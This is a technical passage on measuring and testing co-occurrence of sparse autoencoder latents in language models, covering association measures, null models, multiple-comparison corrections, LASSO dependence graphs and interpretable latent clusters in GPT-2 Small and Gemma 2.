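Unequal activation frequencies probably explain only part of why co-occurrences are concentrated. Dead latents reduce the number of pairs that can occur. The vectors entering and leaving an MLP layer are also closely related, so certain input and output latents will fire together far more often than chance predicts. The penalty on the Jacobian may change which latents the two autoencoders learn, so ordinary autoencoders could have a different distribution of co-occurrences. Dense latents are still a plausible source of the highest counts. A count of 191,000 is about 4% of the 4.5 million tokens, which is what two independent latents would produce if each were active on a fifth of all tokens.

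### Frequent pairs and informative pairs

Uneven frequencies concentrate sightings in a small share of pairs, but the arithmetic doesn't support the stronger claim that they also concentrate the informative co-occurrences, meaning those from which we learn something about the text or the model beyond what we learn from each latent separately. In the example with two groups, 64% of sightings involve a dense latent, yet no pair is informative in this sense because all latents fire independently. Knowing that one is active never changes the probability that another is.

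Dense latents also have a lower maximum ratio of observed to chance co-occurrences. If a latent is active on 10% of tokens and fires every time another latent does, the pair occurs ten times as often as chance predicts, which is the maximum. For two of the non-dense latents in the example, the maximum is about 660 times. The strongest positive associations can therefore occur only between rare latents, which are expected to fire together by chance too rarely in a short sample for the association to be measured well.

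A dense latent can also fire with other latents more often than chance for uninteresting reasons. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in the early layers whose activity largely depends on whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Such a latent will fire with latents for particular nouns more often than chance simply because those words are nouns.

Other dense latents may be easier to interpret by looking at the latents that fire with them. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found dense latents that stay active over long stretches of text but seem to mean different things in different texts. In one text, a pair with opposite directions seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference.

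Sun and colleagues tested this by adding one of the two directions to the model's activations while it continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If these latents take their meaning from the passage, an interpreter would need to know which other latents are active there. Sun and colleagues caution that these latents could instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

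If two features are present on almost every token, the autoencoder can represent them with one latent each or with two latents that each mix both features. Both options use two active latents and can reconstruct the input equally well, so training does little to separate the features. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is why dense latents that track position within a sentence are hard to distinguish from those that track position within a paragraph. Two latents with a very high co-occurrence count may therefore not match separate features of the model.

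Even for single latents, frequency is an imperfect guide to importance. Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents of a trained autoencoder and kept only the top-ranked ones. At every size they tried, reconstruction was better when they ranked latents by average squared activation than by frequency. Squared activation also reflects how strongly a latent fires, which a binary co-occurrence matrix does not record.

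Farnik and colleagues likewise selected pairs for closer study by a criterion other than frequency, the average size of their Jacobian entries. One of the 32 highest-ranked pairs consists of two latents that both fire just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't".

In a more practical test, Clavié and colleagues removed the most frequent latents from a text retriever's search index for MS MARCO and measured how well the system ranked documents. Removing the top 1% of latents lowered the main quality score by 1.0%, removing 5% lowered it by 4.7%, and removing 10% lowered it by 8.3%. The top 1% therefore contributes little to search, while the somewhat less frequent latents together contribute more.

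Removing the most frequent 1% of latents causes little loss partly because of how the system scores documents. It uses BM25, a standard ranking formula that gives less weight to terms that appear in many documents. In the version Clavié and colleagues give, a latent present in half of the documents has a weight of zero. They don't report what happens when they remove the same number of rarer latents, so we can't tell from their results whether frequent latents matter more or less than others. The test also removes single latents, and a pair of frequent latents could identify a smaller set of documents than either one alone.

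## Telling association from chance and from the influence of other latents

Two latents may fire together often only because each one fires often. To find pairs with a real connection, researchers compare the number of times each pair fires together to the number expected by chance. They use several measures, which can rank the same two pairs in opposite orders by strength of association. Even a pair that fires together far more often than expected by chance may do so only because both latents respond to the same topic or tend to fire with the same third latent.

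### Measures of association

For any two latents, each token belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether both latents are active, only the first, only the second, or neither. Suppose that in a million tokens, latent A is active 10,000 times, latent B is active 100 times, and they fire together 80 times. Latents C and D are each active 10,000 times and fire together 200 times.

| Number of tokens | A and B | C and D |
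|---|---|---|
| Both active | 80 | 200 |
| Only the first active | 9,920 | 9,800 |
| Only the second active | 20 | 9,800 |
| Neither active | 989,980 | 980,200 |
| Chance level for both active | 1 | 100 |

Two latents that fire independently would fire together on an average of n_ii n_jj / T tokens, where n_ii and n_jj are the numbers of tokens on which each latent fires and T is the total number of tokens. Latents A and B fire together 80 times as often as this chance level, and C and D twice as often.

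Li and colleagues give formulas for five measures based on such counts: the Jaccard, Dice, overlap, simple matching and phi coefficients. The table below also includes pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio of the pair count to its chance level, and the two directed rates, the shares of each latent's activations that coincide with the other latent. For latents in neighbouring layers, Balcells and colleagues call these rates sufficiency and necessity. In the formulas, n_00 is the number of tokens on which neither latent is active.

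| Measure | Formula | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first latent's activations that include the second | n_ij / n_ii | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Share of the second latent's activations that include the first | n_ij / n_jj | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Overlap | n_ij / min(n_ii, n_jj) | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Dice | 2n_ij / (n_ii + n_jj) | 0.0158 | 0.0200 |
| Jaccard | n_ij / (n_ii + n_jj − n_ij) | 0.0080 | 0.0101 |
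| Simple matching | (n_ij + n_00) / T | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Phi | (T n_ij − n_ii n_jj) / √(n_ii (T − n_ii) n_jj (T − n_jj)) | 0.079 | 0.010 |
| PMI | log₂(T n_ij / (n_ii n_jj)) | 6.3 bits | 1 bit |
| Normalised PMI | PMI / −log₂(n_ij / T) | 0.46 | 0.08 |

C and D have the higher Jaccard similarity, even though B hardly ever fires without A. The reason is that B is much rarer than A. Even if B never fired without A, the two would share only 100 of A's 10,000 tokens, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.01, still below the 0.0101 of C and D. The Jaccard similarity of any two latents can't exceed the ratio of the lower frequency to the higher one. The Dice coefficient has the same problem, since it always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard.

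The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two directed rates, so it is high when a rare latent fires mostly on tokens where a frequent one also fires. But it does not correct for chance, so a dense latent active on 30% of tokens has an overlap of about 0.3 with every unrelated rare latent.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of 0s and 1s in the activity matrix. For latents that fire rarely, it is close to the geometric mean of the two directed rates minus a correction for chance. For A and B, the geometric mean is 0.08 and the correction is 0.001. For C and D, the geometric mean is 0.02 and the correction is 0.01, so the correction removes half of the value. Unequal frequencies also limit phi, but less severely, because its maximum is roughly the square root of the frequency ratio, which is about 0.1 for A and B.

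PMI depends only on the ratio of how often two latents fire together to how often they would by chance. This ratio can't exceed 100 for any pair that includes A, which is a PMI of 6.6 bits, and A and B are close to that maximum. Simple matching also gives A and B the higher value, but for an irrelevant reason, since it counts tokens on which neither latent is active as agreement, and these are nearly all tokens. Two latents that are each active on 0.25% of tokens and never fire together have a simple matching coefficient of 0.995, higher than either pair in the table.

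### Rare latents and low counts

The directed rates, PMI and phi suit rare latents better than Jaccard or Dice, but PMI and phi can be high by chance. Suppose 5,000 latents are each active ten times in the million tokens. They form about 12.5 million pairs, each with an expected 0.0001 joint firings, so chance alone would make about 1,250 pairs fire together. A pair that fires together once has a PMI of 13.3 bits, a normalised PMI of 0.67 and a phi coefficient of 0.10. By all three measures, such pairs would rank above A and B, which fire together 80 times.

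Balcells and colleagues distrust correlations based on fewer than about ten joint activations. A fixed minimum like this is easy to apply but does not suit all pairs equally well. Two dense latents expected to fire together 1,000 times by chance can do so hundreds of times without being associated, but if two latents each fire only ten times, three joint activations are very unlikely to be an accident.

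Normalised PMI divides PMI by the highest value possible for a pair that fires together that often, so two latents that always fire together score 1. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to whole documents, using an autoencoder with 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B. To find unexpected associations, they kept pairs with high normalised PMI but dissimilar labels. In one test, they mixed ten artificial texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, into 990 texts from The Pile. The method found the planted combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only when the documents were in certain orders.

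For two real collections, Jiang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.6 for normalised PMI. This favours latents of similar frequency and can exclude a specific latent that fires only alongside a much more general one. For example, if latent A fires on 10% of texts and latent B on 1%, their normalised PMI is only 0.5 even if B never fires without A. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether their pairs reflected real associations between concepts. They wrote new labels for both latents, had a language model judge which texts matched each label, and recalculated the normalised PMI from these judgements. It was generally higher than for pairs that a language model or a topic model had proposed.

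The right cut-off depends on the kind of relationship a researcher is looking for. Balcells and colleagues wanted latents that pass almost unchanged from one layer to the next. They checked whether the labels of random pairs near a trial cut-off seemed equivalent, adjusted the cut-off accordingly, and settled on a correlation of 0.95 between activation values. That cut-off suits near-duplicates but would exclude almost every pair of a specific latent and a general one.

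### What to compare a pair with

A null model describes how latents would fire if the association of interest did not exist. The simplest treats the two latents' firing as independent on every token. Under this model, the count for C and D would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, so the actual count of 200 is ten standard deviations above the expected count. The number of standard deviations is phi multiplied by √T, which is 79 for A and B.

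Randomly shuffling each latent's column of the activity matrix, separately from the others, produces the same null model. Each latent keeps its frequency but loses any relation to the rest. The average pair count after shuffling equals the chance level, so for a single pair, shuffling adds little to the formula. It is more useful for quantities with no simple formula, such as the number of groups a clustering program finds.

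The choice of what to shuffle also determines which claim is tested. Li and colleagues tested whether their groups of co-occurring latents matched groups based on the latents' directions by randomly reassigning the labels of the direction-based groups. This control suits a claim about geometry, but it doesn't test whether pairs of latents fire together more often than expected by chance.

Independent firing is a poor description of real text in at least three ways:

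- **L0 varies between tokens.** If the average L0 is 41 with a standard deviation of 20, and all latents are equally frequent, the average pair occurs 21% more often than its chance level, simply because some tokens have many active latents. A program can allow for this by repeatedly swapping activations between two tokens, so that every token keeps its L0 and every latent keeps its frequency.
- **Latents fire in bursts.** If C and D each fired in runs of ten tokens, their chance level would still be 100, but the standard deviation would be about 26 instead of 10. A count of 200 would then be less than four standard deviations too high. Shifting each latent's whole column by a random number of tokens preserves the bursts.
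- **Documents have topics.** Two latents that respond to medical text will fire together more often than chance predicts, even if neither has anything to do with the other on any particular token.

Shuffling each latent's activations only within each document removes the effect of topic. The expected pair count for a document is the product of the two latents' counts in it divided by its length, and the total is the sum over all documents. Suppose the million tokens are 1,000 documents of equal length, and C and D fire in the same 500 documents, 20 times each. The expected count is 500 × 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 200, which equals the observed count. The observed count is ten standard deviations above chance under the independent model, but shared topic explains all of the excess.

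Topic is a much less plausible explanation for why A and B fire together. If A were active on 10% of tokens in every document that contained B, ten times its overall frequency, they would still fire together only about 10 times, not 80.

Even after shuffling within documents, two latents can appear associated because a document changes topic halfway through or because both fire on its first token. Grammar can also produce an association, since dense latents that fire on nouns coincide with latents for particular nouns. But a researcher who wants to know which subjects appear together in documents should not remove the effect of topic, because that effect is what they are studying.

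### Testing hundreds of millions of pairs

The p-value of a pair is the probability, under the null model, of a count at least as high as the one observed. For a single pair, a p-value below 0.001 is good evidence of association. But a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, so about 134,000 of them would pass this test even if no latents were associated. With 131,072 latents there are 8.6 billion pairs, and about 8.6 million would pass.

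*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting correlations without allowing for the number of comparisons. To select single latents, it uses artificial copies called knockoffs, which have the same statistical relationships to one another as the real latents but no further connection to the outcome of interest. A real latent is selected only if it outperforms its copy, and the number of selected latents that are false discoveries is estimated from how often copies outperform real latents.

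The number of tests matters less when many associations are real. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells whose tokens are genes. One layer's autoencoder had 4,608 latents, which form 10.6 million pairs. Kendiukhov kept the pairs whose PMI was high enough to give a p-value below 0.001 against permuted data. We would expect about 10,600 pairs to pass by chance, but 446,324 passed, so at most about 2.4% of those should be false discoveries.

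The reliability of that percentage depends on the null model. The 4.06 million tokens came from 2,000 cells, and genes in the same cell are not independent observations. If the permutation moved activations freely between cells, many of the pairs could reflect differences between cells, just as pairs in text can reflect differences between documents.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the acceptable p-value by the number of tests. Keeping the probability of any false discovery among 134 million pairs below 5% requires a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each pair, or a joint activation count just over six standard deviations above chance. C and D pass if their activations are independent from token to token, but fail if those activations come in runs of ten. Two latents that each fire ten times pass if they fire together three times.

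The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted pairs, which suits a search for candidates to examine further. The procedure sorts all M p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last rank r at which the p-value is at most qr/M, where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. It then accepts the first r pairs. If a million of the 134 million pairs pass with q at 10%, the cut-off is about 0.0007, and up to 100,000 of the accepted pairs may be false.

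The usual guarantee for this procedure holds when the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways, but tests of pairs that share a latent are not independent. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses e-BH, a variant that remains valid under any dependence between tests. It replaces p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no effect, so a large e-value is evidence of an effect. Khera tests whether removing single latents changes the model's behaviour, but the same method could apply to pairs.

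Estimating a p-value as small as 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one pair by shuffling the data would take billions of shuffles. A more practical method is to run the whole search on a few shuffled copies of the data and count how many pairs pass. This estimates the total number of false discoveries but doesn't give each pair its own p-value.

With enough text, nearly every association becomes statistically significant, however weak. A phi coefficient of 0.001 is ten standard deviations above chance in a sample of 100 million tokens. A significance test can therefore rule out chance, but judging how strong an association is requires one of the measures above.

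### Associations that run through another latent

Two latents can also be associated because both are associated with a third. Suppose latent Z is active throughout computer code, on 100,000 of a million tokens. Latents F and G fire only in code, each on a random tenth of Z's tokens. They are then active 10,000 times each and fire together 1,000 times, ten times as often as expected by chance. Within code, however, 1,000 is the number we would expect if F and G were unrelated, so once we know whether Z is active, knowing whether F is active doesn't help us predict G.

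Two latents are conditionally dependent if they remain associated after taking all other latents into account. With only one other latent, Z, we can check whether latents F and G are conditionally dependent using their partial correlation. Its numerator is the correlation between F and G minus the product of their correlations with Z. The correlation (phi coefficient) between F and G is 0.091, and each has a correlation of 0.302 with Z. Since 0.302 × 0.302 is 0.091, the partial correlation is zero.

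Other latents can also hide a dependence. If F and G fired together only 100 times, that would exactly match chance, and their phi coefficient would be zero. Yet within code they would fire together a tenth as often as expected, a negative dependence that pair counts alone would not show.

A dictionary has thousands of potential Zs for every pair. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, showed how to handle many variables at once with one regression per variable. Applied to latents, the method predicts the activation of one latent as a weighted sum of the activations of all others. The LASSO chooses the weights θ that minimise

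(average squared prediction error) + λ Σ |θ_j|

The penalty λ makes most weights exactly zero, and the latents with non-zero weights are the predicted latent's neighbours. Repeating this for every latent gives a graph whose edges join neighbours. In the example, Z would be a neighbour of both F and G, but F and G would not be neighbours of each other.

When variables jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, a variable with zero weight in the best linear prediction of another is independent of it given all the others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, under certain conditions, the LASSO finds the correct neighbours as the amount of data grows, even with many more variables than observations. The true graph must be sparse, the partial correlations can't be too weak, and no variable may be almost a combination of the others. They also showed that the λ that best predicts new data, which is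 the usual choice, includes unrelated variables, so the penalty must be higher for the graph to be correct.

### Graphs of conditional dependence between latents

A preliminary run applied this approach to a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, using text from FineWeb, a large web corpus. The autoencoder has about 131,000 latents, of which 133.7 were active on the average token. Because regressing each latent on all the others would take a great deal of computation, the program first screened the pairs. It calculated ordinary correlations, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and kept a limited number of the strongest candidates for each latent. It then ran one LASSO regression per latent and kept an edge between two latents only if each one's regression selected the other.

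The program repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of the text. It also ran the procedure on a copy of each sample with each latent shuffled separately. The table shows how many edges appeared in at least a given number of samples.

| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data | Estimated share of false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
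| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

An edge that appears in only one sample is therefore almost worthless as evidence, while one that appears in two is probably not due to chance. The 57,047 edges that appear in at least two samples make up about one in 150,000 of the possible pairs, or less than one edge per latent. The 302 edges that appear in every sample involve only 227 latents.

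Of these 227 latents, 98 belong to one large connected group. Several small groups have a clear grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" with a description, or "which", "who" and "that" followed by a verb. Many of the smallest groups seem to contain near-duplicate latents. So the most stable edges mainly reflect basic grammar and redundancy in the dictionary. Both are common in any sample of text, which may be why these edges appear every time.

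Shuffling every latent separately destroys all associations, including those due to topic or a third latent. The comparison behind the table's percentages therefore shows that about 96.5% of the 57,047 edges reflect some association, but not necessarily conditional dependence. If the LASSO failed to remove an indirect link, such as the one between F and G, that link would appear in sample after sample and never in the shuffled data.

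*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also combines screening, one LASSO regression per latent and a comparison with resampled null data. It applies these methods to Gemma Scope autoencoders on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, which covers hazardous biology knowledge. The resulting graphs are sparse and stable under resampling, and many neighbouring latents have related meanings. Neither the angles between decoder directions nor ordinary correlations explain the graphs well, so the regressions seem to add information that a list of strongly correlated pairs would lack.

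Some edges in these graphs appear in both corpora and others in only one, so conditional dependence, like a pair count, depends on the text. For example, two latents may be independent given the other latents in web pages but not in biology texts. Edges found in both corpora are therefore more likely to reflect a property of the autoencoder or the language model.

### Limits of these graphs

Activations are far from Gaussian, since each latent is zero on most tokens. Linear regression can therefore leave a partial correlation between latents that are independent given the others. Suppose two independent latents are each active on 10% of tokens, and F and G can fire only when both are active, each independently with probability one half. F and G are then independent given these two latents, but their partial correlation is 0.45, because a weighted sum can't represent the condition that both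 must be active.

The conditions for the LASSO to find the correct graph may also fail. Near-duplicate latents predict each other so well that the regression has little basis for choosing between them. In a TopK autoencoder, exactly k latents are active on every token, so whether one latent is active follows exactly from the others. Without the penalty, a regression on the 0s and 1s could predict each latent perfectly by giving every other latent a weight of −1, which would make all latents neighbours of one another. Activation values are less rigidly linked, but they are still constrained because only k latents can be active on each token.

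The Gemma 2 27B run used only 200 activation samples per latent. If these are tokens on which the latent is active, another latent of average frequency would fire by chance on a mean of 0.2 tokens out of the 200. Even if it fired with the first latent ten times as often as chance predicts, it would fire on only two of the tokens on average, and on none of them 13% of the time. The procedure is therefore likely to miss many moderate associations between rare latents, so a missing edge is weak evidence that two latents are conditionally independent.

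Screening also limits a latent's neighbours in the graph to the number of candidates the program keeps, even if the latent really has more. Screening by correlation removes pairs like the version of F and G that avoid each other within code, since their overall correlation is zero. It can also create false edges, because if Z isn't among the candidates for F, the regression can't use Z to explain the association between F and G.

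In one simulated scenario in *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2026), screening followed by LASSO found about 60% of the true predictors, but it selected 172 variables on average, and 91% of them were false. A more elaborate screening method with a different penalty made almost no false selections but found only 21% of the true predictors. The simulated data don't resemble activations, and neither procedure required edges to appear in several samples and in both directions, a requirement that should remove many false edges. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the output of a single regression as a list of real neighbours.

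### Whether three latents fire together more than their pairs predict

The methods so far concern pairs of latents, even when they take other latents into account. Three latents have eight combinations of active and inactive. If we know the total number of tokens, the count for each latent and the count for each pair, we can work out the counts of all eight combinations once we also know how many tokens activate all three latents. To test for an association specific to the triple, we need to predict that last number from the pairs.

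Neuroscientists face the same problem with groups of neurons, and one of their methods is the pairwise maximum-entropy model. Of all probability distributions with the observed frequencies and pair counts, it is the one that assumes the least about everything else. If x_i is 1 when latent i is active and 0 otherwise, it has the form

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ h_i x_i + Σ J_ij x_i x_j)

where the first sum runs over latents and the second over pairs. A program adjusts each h_i until the latent frequencies match the data and each J_ij until the pair counts do. There is no term for triples. For three latents, this means that the association between two of them, measured as an odds ratio, is the same whether or not the third is active.

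Suppose that code also activates a latent H in the same way as F and G, on a random tenth of Z's tokens. Each of the three latents then fires on 10,000 tokens, and each pair fires together on 1,000. If all three fired independently, we would expect them to fire together on one token in the million. The pairwise model predicts about 385 such tokens, with a standard deviation of about 11 given the pair counts, if tokens are independent.

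Each of the 100,000 code tokens has a one in 1,000 chance of activating all three latents, so the true expected number of triple activations is 100. This is 100 times what independence predicts, so a researcher using that baseline would see a strong positive association. But it is only about a quarter of what the pairwise model predicts, so by that baseline the triple occurs less often than expected.

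In this example, the discrepancy arises because the model leaves out Z, not because F, G and H have a special relationship. A pairwise model of all four latents would fit exactly, because F, G and H are independent once we know whether Z is active. Before interpreting a triple, we should therefore add latents that fire with all three of its members, and repeat the test within documents or with each token's L0 held fixed.

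The method doesn't scale to a whole dictionary. An exact calculation for k latents involves 2^k combinations, which is easy for ten latents and impossible for thousands. There are also too many triples to test them all, so a researcher would have to choose some in advance, such as those within groups of strongly associated latents. They should choose the triples using one part of the corpus and test them on another, since using the same text for both would exaggerate the results.

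Pair counts nearly determine the triple count when latent C rarely fires without A and rarely fires without B. All three are then active on nearly all of C's tokens. Balcells and colleagues used this reasoning to look for approximate logical relationships between latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small. For example, a layer 2 latent for mentions of Estonia fires almost only when two layer 1 latents are active, one for places in the Baltic region and another for place names, especially Estonian ones. The directed rates in their examples are at least 0.999.

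Balcells and colleagues describe such cases as resembling AND gates, but the rates establish only half of this relationship, that the Estonia latent rarely fires unless both earlier latents do. An AND gate must also fire whenever both are active, which we can check by counting how often all three fire together. Their OR gates have the same problem, because the later latent fires whenever either earlier latent does but could also fire without them.

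Their study, the clustering by Li and colleagues, Kendiukhov's gene networks and the LASSO graphs all describe relationships between pairs of latents. None compares counts of three latents firing together with the predictions of a pairwise model, so they don't show how often groups of latents have associations that their pairs don't account for.

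## Groups of latents that fire on the same token

Pairs of associated latents can form larger groups, and some latents may be easier to interpret as part of a group than alone. Clarke and colleagues (2024) carried out the most detailed search for groups that fire on the same token, using autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They proposed two explanations for the groups they found, and later work on curved features suggests a third.

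### From counts to clusters

Clarke and colleagues studied layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with seven dictionaries, which double in size from 768 to 49,152 latents. They also studied layer 0 of that model and four layers of Gemma 2 2B, for which they used Gemma Scope dictionaries. They ran text through each model in batches of 4,096 tokens and recorded which latents were active on each token, using the activation threshold of 1.5 for GPT-2 Small.

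They then counted how often each pair fired together and converted the counts to Jaccard similarities, because a few latents are active on so many tokens that they would dominate the raw counts. In the resulting graph, each latent is a node, and each edge's weight is the Jaccard similarity of the two latents it joins. Most latents initially have many weak edges. A program searches for a cut-off at which removing every edge below it leaves at most 200 latents in the largest connected group. Latents with no remaining edges are isolated, and the others form clusters.

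Two latents can be in the same cluster without ever firing on the same token. If latent A has an edge to B and B has an edge to C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C never fire together.

In the last step, Clarke and colleagues examined activation strengths, which the counts leave out. For each cluster, they collected tokens that activate it and described each token by the activations of the cluster's latents. A cluster of eight latents gives eight numbers per token, which is too many to plot. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the tokens vary most, so two or three axes can show most of the variation.

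### Results for different dictionary sizes

Clarke and colleagues compared how often each pair of latents fired together with how often it would by chance. The counts spread further above and below chance than they would if latents fired independently. Pairs that fired together more often than chance became less common as the dictionaries grew.

In the largest dictionary, an average pair would fire together so rarely by chance that sampling alone could explain part of this spread. The comparison is more convincing for the small dictionaries. If the smallest had about 30 active latents per token, as the larger ones did, an average pair would fire together about 3,100 times by chance. (It had somewhat fewer, so the true figure is lower.) If tokens were independent, this count would vary by only about 56 from sample to sample, so a count of 2,000 or 5,000 would be clear evidence of association.

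Most latents were isolated. Larger dictionaries had smaller clusters and a smaller share of latents in clusters, although this share eventually levelled off. In Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders with a lower L0 also had smaller clusters on average.

Clarke and colleagues also counted active clusters per token, including each cluster once however many of its latents fired. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of active clusters stayed close to the number of active latents, so the latents active on a token must come mostly from different clusters.

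### How the cut-off affects cluster size

The limit of 200 latents makes the dictionaries hard to compare. A group of 200 is 26% of the smallest dictionary but 0.4% of the largest. Each dictionary also has its own cut-off for Jaccard similarity, so the same similarity may give a pair an edge in one dictionary but not in another.

A fixed limit on the size of the largest group can by itself make the average group smaller in a larger graph. If we add edges at random to 768 nodes until the largest group has about 200 members, roughly 69% of the nodes end up in a group of two or more, and these groups average about six members. With 49,152 nodes and the same limit, about 59% of the nodes end up in such groups, which average about four members.

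Real co-occurrence graphs are far from random, and most of their latents are isolated, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how much of the measured decline comes from the limit of 200. We could find out by using one cut-off for every dictionary, or by applying the same limit to shuffled activations.

Whether a latent counts as isolated also depends on the choice of cut-off. In GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of latents for the months of the year that lacks May. The dictionary has a latent for May, but it is isolated. An isolated latent may still have related latents in the dictionary, and its firing may depend on theirs.

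### "Some of" and "all of"

One of the clearest clusters comes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an average L0 of 80. It fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Clarke and colleagues describe four of its latents:

| Latent | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| Hub, active in every case | "one of our most popular packages" |
| "One of n" | "just one of five members" |
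| "Some of" | "some of the youngsters" |
| "All of" | "all of them signed" |

We could guess the meanings of combinations of these latents from their parts. When the "some of" and "all of" latents fire with the hub, the phrase is usually something like "most of". When "one of n" fires with "all of", the phrase is usually "each of" or "both of".

The text tends to express a smaller quantity, such as "many of", when the "some of" latent activates more strongly, and a larger one, such as "almost all of", when the "all of" latent does. Between these phrases, the average activation of one latent falls gradually as the other's rises. A binary activity matrix has the same entries for both phrases because the same latents are active on each. Pair counts can therefore identify this cluster, but not which quantity the text expresses.

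The "one of n" latent is harder to explain. Both models process text from left to right, so when Gemma 2 2B reaches "of" in "one of five members", it has not yet processed "five". The latent can respond only to earlier words that make a number likely. Clarke and colleagues say the distinction between "one of" and "one of n" is the least clear in the cluster, and suspect their labels missed some cases where the text implied a total elsewhere.

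The mixing also depends on how many latents the autoencoder activates per token. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster of five latents in another autoencoder for the same layer, with an average L0 of 22, and the categories in that cluster were much more distinct. The blend of "some of" and "all of" may therefore result as much from the training settings as from how the model represents quantity.

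### Uses of "how"

The second cluster has five latents and comes from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, in the dictionary of 24,576 latents. It fires mostly on the word "how" and separates three of its uses:

- **degree**, as in "I think it shows just how difficult this issue is"
- **manner**, as in "guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"
- **question**, as in "How did you guys meet?"

One latent fires most strongly for questions and another for degree, while two share the manner cases. On clear examples, most of the activation comes from the latents for one use. On less clear examples, Clarke and colleagues found that activation is split mainly between the latents for the two nearest uses, with weak activation in the rest of the cluster. For example, "how I train you" could be part of a question or a statement. They suggest that several latents fire because the model has not resolved which reading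 applies, and that the split might measure the model's uncertainty.

However, GPT-2 Small has not yet processed the phrase after "how", so that phrase can't make the latents fire together. The explanation has to depend on whether the words before "how" leave its use open. "Just how" strongly suggests that an adjective will follow, and a capitalised "How" after a speaker's name suggests a question. To test the explanation, we could compare the split between latents with the model's predictions for the next word. If the split reflects uncertainty, tokens with mixed activation should also have mixed predictions, such as similar probabilities for "difficult" and "did". Sorting examples by whether the whole phrase looks ambiguous to a person is a weaker test.

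Clarke and colleagues report a similar cluster in Gemma 2 2B, which fires on the apostrophe or the "s" after it in possessives. They describe three of its latents as distinguishing objects ("the y-axes' ranges"), particular people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and generic people ("the sellers' promise"). The last two latents may partly track spelling, since the examples for particular people all have an apostrophe followed by "s", including "Buyer's" and "Woman's", while those for generic people all have a bare apostrophe, including the names "Majors'" and "Jones'". If so, tokens that activate both need not be ambiguous about the type of person.

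### Days of the week

A third cluster, from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, has seven latents that each fire on one day of the week, and an eighth, the hub, that has edges to the others. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space. Clarke and colleagues found that the hub fires alongside the latent for any day when the token has no leading space. On those tokens, the hub and the day's own latent are about equally active. The cluster shows how inspecting a latent alone can mislead, because the texts on which the hub is most active make it look like a second latent for Tuesday.

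Each day latent fires only on its own day, so the day latents seldom if ever fire together. They form a cluster only because each has an edge to the hub, and those edges can be weak. If all seven days were equally common and one mention in ten lacked the space, the Jaccard similarity between the hub and each day latent would be about 0.06. A cut-off above that value would leave all eight latents isolated.

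The same layer has other clusters of this shape. In one, the hub separates "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, and in another it separates words such as "German" from their plurals.

### Composition and ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues sort most of their examples into two kinds. In composition, each latent stands for a separate property, such as a day or a missing space, and together they stand for something more specific. In ambiguity, the latents stand for competing readings of one token, such as "how".

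Little composition was expected, because the sparsity penalty favours giving each combination its own latent. In earlier toy experiments, autoencoders had learned latents for whole combinations even when the data contained only the separate parts. Real dictionaries may show composition because they have too few latents. For example, a GPT-2 Small cluster seems to record how far a character is from the start of the random string in a shortened web address. It has five latents for strings of about ten characters, and a larger dictionary could give each position its own latent. In that case, the composition would result from the dictionary's size and might not reflect anything about the language model.

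In a larger dictionary, clusters that come from composition should break up as more specific latents become available. Clusters that come from ambiguity might grow, since the dictionary can have latents for more readings, and several of these would still need to fire when the text supports several readings. Clarke and colleagues raise both possibilities but don't measure the two kinds of cluster separately, so the overall decline in cluster size they report doesn't show which kind disappeared.

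### Several latents for one curved feature

Both explanations assume that each latent has its own meaning. Several latents may also divide up a single feature that has more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) shows that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. One latent can't represent the whole circle because a circle lies in a plane and each latent adds only a single direction.

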